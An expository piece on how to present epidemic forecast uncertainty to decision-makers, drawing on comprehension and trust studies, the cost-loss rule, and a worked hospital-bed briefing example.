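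A policymaker who receives a chart often has to explain it to someone more senior, which Hadley and colleagues call *re-translation*. A shaded band is hard to describe from memory in a meeting, so the main result also needs to be stated in a sentence that people can repeat without changing its meaning.

### What people understand

The interviews show what people liked, but people can misread a chart they like. In an October 2020 study, 301 American adults recruited online each used one of four displays of the same hypothetical influenza forecast. For each of four decisions, such as when to stop sending a child to daycare, they advised a friend and answered two factual questions about the forecast.

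| Display | Correct answers, out of 8 | Confidence in own advice, out of 5 | Rated helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Tree map (rectangles sized by probability) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Probability curve | 5.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% confidence interval | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

People understood the interval least, yet they were as confident with it as with the bar chart. Across all participants, confidence was practically uncorrelated with the number of correct answers. If a health department asks its users whether a chart is clear, they could therefore say yes even though they misread it.

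Participants with a medical background scored 1.7 points lower than others after adjusting for education, age and several other characteristics. They may have relied on familiarity and read less carefully. But a third of the online sample claimed such a background, and those who did finished faster, so some may have been clicking through without reading.

Changing how the band looks seems to matter less than explaining it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of drawing uncertainty around a line. In the first test, 94 participants estimated the probability that the predicted value would fall within a given range. They did clearly worst with coloured markers, and there were no significant differences among the other four designs, which were a plain band, overlapping bands, a blur and circles of varying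 size. In a second test, 31 people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience did slightly better with the circles than with the blur, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.058). The published scores are relative, so they don't show how many percentage points people were wrong by.

In about a third of the tasks in the second test, participants said they lacked the information to answer. Some didn't know how the interval related to a probability, and others wanted to know about the model. A line of text under the chart could solve the first problem.

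Evidence from a different kind of health message also favours plain wording. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, a pair of randomised trials from 2025, participants judged how sure they could be that wearing glasses affects the chance of catching COVID-19. In the American trial, plain language raised the share who answered correctly from 21% to 37%, a gain of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 29). In the Norwegian trial, the gain was 10 points (−6 to 26).

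### One forecast or ten

During the pandemic, the CDC website showed the forecasts of individual teams and an ensemble made from their medians. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (2025), compared how these displays affect people's judgement. In April 2021, 309 American adults saw ten teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases, the ensemble, or both. They gave a 95% range for the next week's cases per 100,000 people and advised friends on whether to send a child back to school. Those who had seen only one display then saw both and answered again.

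| First display | Average width of range | Width after seeing both | Advised school | Advised school after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 | 296 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Ensemble | 256 | 403 | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Both | 305 | | 55.4% | |

Two of the ten forecasts were unusually high, and they seem to have made people more cautious. The evidence on the widths is weaker than the averages suggest, because the difference between the groups was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The difference in advice was significant (p = 0.033).

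Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default, partly because the three groups' final ranges did not differ significantly. But on average, the two groups that started with one display almost swapped range widths, which doesn't look much like convergence. Each may have reacted mainly to the newly added display. These groups' advice hardly changed, so the first chart people see may have a lasting effect on what they decide.

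Even people who read the forecast correctly may not act on it consistently. The friends in the scenario had set a limit of 300 cases per 100,000. Of the people who saw both displays from the start, 64% thought cases would probably exceed that limit, but 55% advised sending the child to school, so at least 20% gave advice that contradicted their own reading of the forecast. In the other two groups the minimum was 16%. Some of them may have had other reasons for their advice, but it is risky to leave readers to connect the forecast to the decision themselves.

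In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 316 people whether to recommend influenza vaccination, and varied only the order of the ten forecasts. The average range was 839 when the forecasts were sorted by interval width, which made the outliers stand out, and 657 when the order was random. Over 90% of people in every group recommended vaccination, so the order made little difference to the decision.

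Whether a chart shows cumulative or weekly deaths can also change how worried people feel. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 1,200 Californians one of 16 charts of the same COVID-19 deaths in October 2020. Participants rated the risk to themselves and others on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the chart. Charts of cumulative deaths raised the ratings by about a third of a point, while charts of weekly deaths had no clear effect. A cumulative curve can't fall, and weekly deaths were falling at the time, so the direction of the line may explain much of the difference.

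The type of uncertainty display mattered less. The average rating of perceived risk rose by 0.14 points with a chart of all the available models and by 0.09 with a 95% band, but fell by 0.03 with a 50% band. A narrow band may make a forecast look safer, even though the model is the same. Padilla and colleagues measured perceived risk, so their results can't show which chart gave people the most accurate impression.

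### From simulated futures to a probability

A forecaster can do part of the reader's work by calculating the probability of the event that matters for the decision. Suppose that a hospital has 110 beds for respiratory patients and that the model has produced 4,000 simulated futures for the next 14 days. In 620 of them, demand exceeds 110 beds on at least one day. The estimated probability of a shortage is

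$$p=\frac{620}{4000}=15.5\%.$$

An estimate of 15.5% is better reported as "about 15%", because the decimal is too precise for the number of draws. With 4,000 independent draws, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.155\times0.845/4000}$, or 0.6 percentage points. If the effective sample size is only 400, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the probability could be anywhere from 12% to 19% even if the model is perfect.

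The forecast should simulate actual demand for beds, which can differ from the number in the data. It should include random variation in the number of real patients but leave out reporting errors. If day-to-day scatter comes from late or mistaken reports, adding it to the forecast creates false shortages. An independent 3% chance each day of wrongly crossing the limit becomes a 35% chance of doing so at least once over 14 days.

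### When the risk is high enough to act

Whether a 15% risk is worth acting on depends on how much acting would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose the hospital can open 30 reserve beds for £60,000. In a shortage, the extra beds would save £600,000 by preventing cancelled operations and emergency transfers.

Let $C$ be the cost of acting and $L$ the loss that acting would prevent if the shortage happens. Some loss, $U$, may occur in a shortage whatever the hospital does. The average cost of opening the beds is $C+pU$, and the average cost of leaving them closed is $p(L+U)$. Opening them is cheaper on average if

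$$C+pU<p(L+U),\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

The threshold is £60,000 / £600,000, or 10%. At a probability of 15.5%, the hospital should open the beds, because leaving them closed would lose an avoidable £93,000 on average. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule.

The manager may not know the avoidable loss very accurately, but it's often easier to judge whether a loss is above some figure than to estimate it. Here, that figure is £60,000 divided by 0.155, or about £387,000. Opening the beds is worthwhile if a shortage would cause at least that much avoidable loss.

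The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The probability is well calibrated. If shortages actually follow only 8% of forecasts like this one, the hospital should leave the beds closed.
- The hospital has to decide now. If it can wait a week and still open the beds in time, waiting may be better because the next forecast will have more data.
- Costs and losses are in the same units. Putting deaths and cancelled operations on one scale is a value judgement, and the forecaster shouldn't make it alone.
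- Only the average cost matters. A hospital that couldn't cope with a single severe shortage should act at a lower probability.
- Acting reduces the damage from high demand without changing the demand itself.
- Every shortage causes the same avoidable loss.

Adding reserve beds satisfies the fifth assumption, but closing schools does not, because a closure is meant to reduce the number of patients. To evaluate a closure, the modeller has to simulate the epidemic with and without it. If the probability of a shortage is $p_0$ without the closure and $p_1$ with it, and each shortage costs $L$ in total, the closure is worthwhile when $p_0-p_1>C/L$.

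The last assumption is usually wrong, because being 40 beds short is worse than being one bed short. A program can avoid this assumption by calculating the avoidable loss in each simulated future, counting zero where there is no shortage. The hospital should then act if the average loss over all 4,000 futures exceeds the cost of acting.

### The Decision Uncertainty Toolkit

Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, offer a measure that takes the size and length of a shortage into account. Their free R package, DUToolkit, compares policies by how far the simulations go over a limit. If $O_{nt}$ is the number of patients in simulation $n$ on day $t$, and $D_t$ is the number of beds, the expected risk over $N$ simulations is

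$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t \max(O_{nt}-D_t,\,0).$$

For hospital beds, this is the average number of patient-days above capacity, so being five beds short for three days counts as 15. For targets that a policy should reach, such as a number of vaccinations, the formula adds up the shortfalls instead.

Wiggins and colleagues illustrate it with an invented choice between closing schools and requiring masks, using 1,727 simulations of 200 days and a capacity of 750 beds:

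| | No action | Close schools | Require masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak demand, beds | | 767 | 781 |
| Probability of exceeding capacity | | 49% | 53% |
| Expected risk, patient-days above capacity | 45,513 | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Change in expected risk | | −91.5% | −92.8% |

A bed shortage is less likely if schools close, but requiring masks leads to fewer patient-days above capacity because demand peaks and falls faster. Closing schools is the better choice if any shortage would be a disaster, while requiring masks is better if the harm grows with each patient who lacks a bed.

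Comparing each policy with no action, the toolkit's preferred method, makes the policies look almost identical. A decision-maker choosing between masks and closing schools needs a direct comparison of the two, which shows that masks have 15% less expected risk, or 595 fewer patient-days above capacity.

Wiggins and colleagues give the average excess at the peak under school closures as 17 beds, which is the average peak of 767 minus the capacity of 750. This understates the expected shortage because it lets spare beds in some simulations cancel out shortages in others. If the peaks follow a lognormal distribution with the published 95% range of 333 to 1,533, calculating the excess within each simulation before averaging, and counting it as zero when there are spare beds, gives about 130 beds.

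The expected risk is also a simplification, because it is the same whether a hospital is one bed short for 100 days or ten beds short for ten days, and whether an excess of 10 is certain or there is an even chance of 0 or 20. A hospital may be able to handle a small excess by moving some patients to other wards, but not a large one. Wiggins and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with a higher limit, such as 1,000 beds, and warn against using the expected risk by itself.

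They therefore supply charts with it. A fan plot shows the outcome over time with the limit drawn across it. Other plots show the distribution of the peak, with the part above the limit shaded, and how the distribution changes in the weeks before and after. The peak plots avoid the problem with joined daily intervals because the program finds the peak within each simulation.

Wiggins and colleagues held one workshop with nine modellers and another with seven decision-makers. The decision-makers were interested in the fan plots and the standard text descriptions, while the modellers wanted to extract probabilities for different limits. Nobody has yet shown that the toolkit improves understanding or decisions.

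### What to write beside the interval

A briefing should state what a forecast interval counts, and for which place and date. Readers can't interpret "53 to 133" without knowing whether it refers to daily admissions, occupied beds or reported cases, which can differ by a factor of ten and peak at different times. The briefing should also give the probability level, since readers may otherwise take the upper limit as the worst that can happen. For a central 95% interval, it can add that there is about a 1 in 40 chance of a higher number.

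The interval includes only the uncertainty that the model represents. For a deterministic SIR forecast with a constant transmission rate, the main omission is usually a change in behaviour or policy. The briefing should name the one or two omissions most likely to matter in the coming weeks. Readers can easily skip a long list of standard caveats, and the same list every week doesn't alert them to an upcoming change such as a school holiday.

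Past coverage helps the reader judge the forecaster, as many of Christen and colleagues' respondents already did when deciding whom to trust. It should be calculated from forecasts made with the data available at the time and for the same number of days ahead as the current forecast. If 95% intervals contained 17 of the last 20 counts, the briefing can include that figure and note that about 19 would be expected, though the small shortfall might be chance. The timing of the misses is more informative, because a model with good average coverage can still fail whenever cases start to rise.

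A *forecast* gives probabilities for what will happen, whereas a *what-if scenario* describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as reopening schools on a certain date, without saying how likely that condition is. Policymakers in both interview studies valued scenarios, which are often the right way to compare policies. But three scenario curves on one chart look like the low, middle and high estimates of a single forecast. Giving each scenario its own chart, with the condition in the title, makes this misreading less likely. The charts should use the same axes so that readers can compare them.

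Later counts can show that a forecast was wrong, but they fairly test a scenario only if its condition came true. Forecasts can have a similar problem if people act on them. *Communicating About Disease Forecasting*, a guide from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) in the United States, includes advice from Utah's health department to remind audiences that models can affect the future as well as predict it. If a warning leads people to stay at home, the predicted wave may never arrive. Forecasters who want to use this defence should state their assumptions about behaviour in advance, because otherwise they could use it to excuse any mistake.

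A forecast should reach far enough ahead for decision-makers to act on it. If staffing extra beds takes five days, a three-day forecast is too short to inform that decision. The forecast should stop at the point where past forecasts were no more accurate than a simple baseline, even if the model can project further. Most forecast hubs stop at about four weeks. Scenarios are better for longer-term planning because they are not presented as predictions.

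Utah also advises against showing models with conflicting results, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' recommendation to show all ten forecasts along with the ensemble. Conflicting charts without an explanation probably do confuse people, but hiding the disagreement makes the forecast look more certain than it is. A reasonable compromise is to lead with the ensemble, show the individual forecasts faintly behind it, and explain any outlier in a sentence. A hospital may want to know, for example, that one model predicts twice as many patients because it assumes that immunity has faded.

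### Trust and delay

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether it does with 10,519 people in 12 countries at the start of the pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read that there was some uncertainty and the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

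In one experiment, giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in the people who produced it. A vague sentence about uncertainty could reduce both. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, included projections of future deaths, and a numerical range again had minimal effect. These results support giving a range and avoiding general statements that the future is uncertain.

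However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, found that across several studies, 25% to 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It also describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening, in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information.

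People don't seem to react worse to uncertainty when the topic is contested. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, on topics including climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

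On balance, a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, at least when people first see it. The experiments mostly tested members of the public who read a short text once. A health minister who receives a forecast every week will also see how often it is wrong. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a 2021 study of COVID-19 predictions, points out that confident predictions may reduce trust in science if they turn out to be wrong. That is a plausible reason to report uncertainty honestly, but a long-term experiment would be better evidence.

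Showing uncertainty may also lead people to delay action, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which flood experts were more likely to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation when shown a set of individual forecasts. In their own experiment, though, people who saw ten separate forecasts were the most cautious about sending a child to school. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* reports two 2021 experiments with night-time temperature forecasts, in which people also made more cautious decisions about resources when the forecast was more uncertain.

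More uncertainty can in fact be a reason to act sooner. Suppose the hospital's median forecast for a given day is 84 occupied beds, well below its capacity of 110. The probability of a shortage on that day depends on the width of the interval (assuming a lognormal forecast):

| 95% prediction interval | Probability of needing more than 110 beds |
|---|---|
| 66 to 106 | 1% |
| 53 to 133 | 13% |
| 38 to 184 | 25% |

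A manager who sees only the median would leave the reserve beds closed in all three cases. With an action threshold of 10%, the hospital should open them in the second and third. If the median were above capacity, extra uncertainty would instead lower the forecast probability of a shortage. In both situations, setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to use uncertainty as an excuse, because the hospital has already decided how much risk justifies acting.

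### An interval rewritten as a briefing

On 4 December, the hospital's forecaster has this result for 18 December: *occupied respiratory beds, median 84, 95% prediction interval 53–133*. In 620 of the 4,000 simulations, demand exceeds 110 beds on at least one day before then, and in 80 it exceeds the 140 beds available with the reserve open. The past record and the costs are invented, like the rest of the example. A briefing for the hospital's director could read:

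> **Respiratory beds, 4 to 18 December.** We recommend opening the 30 reserve beds today. There is about a 15% chance that the hospital will need more than its 110 beds on at least one day in the next two weeks, and opening the reserve cuts the chance of running out to about 2%. The reserve costs £60,000 and would save about £600,000 in a shortage, so it is worth opening if the risk is above 10%. Staffing takes five days, so waiting for the next forecast on Friday 11 December could be too late. We expect about 84 occupied beds on 18 December, with a 95% chance that the number will be between 53 and 133 and about a 1 in 40 chance that it will be higher. The forecast assumes that people keep meeting as often as they do now, without extra Christmas gatherings. A separate what-if chart shows the possible effect of those gatherings. At two weeks ahead, the 95% range contained 17 of the last 20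 counts, when about 19 would be expected. In all three misses the forecast was too low and admissions were rising, as they are now, so the real risk may be above 15%.
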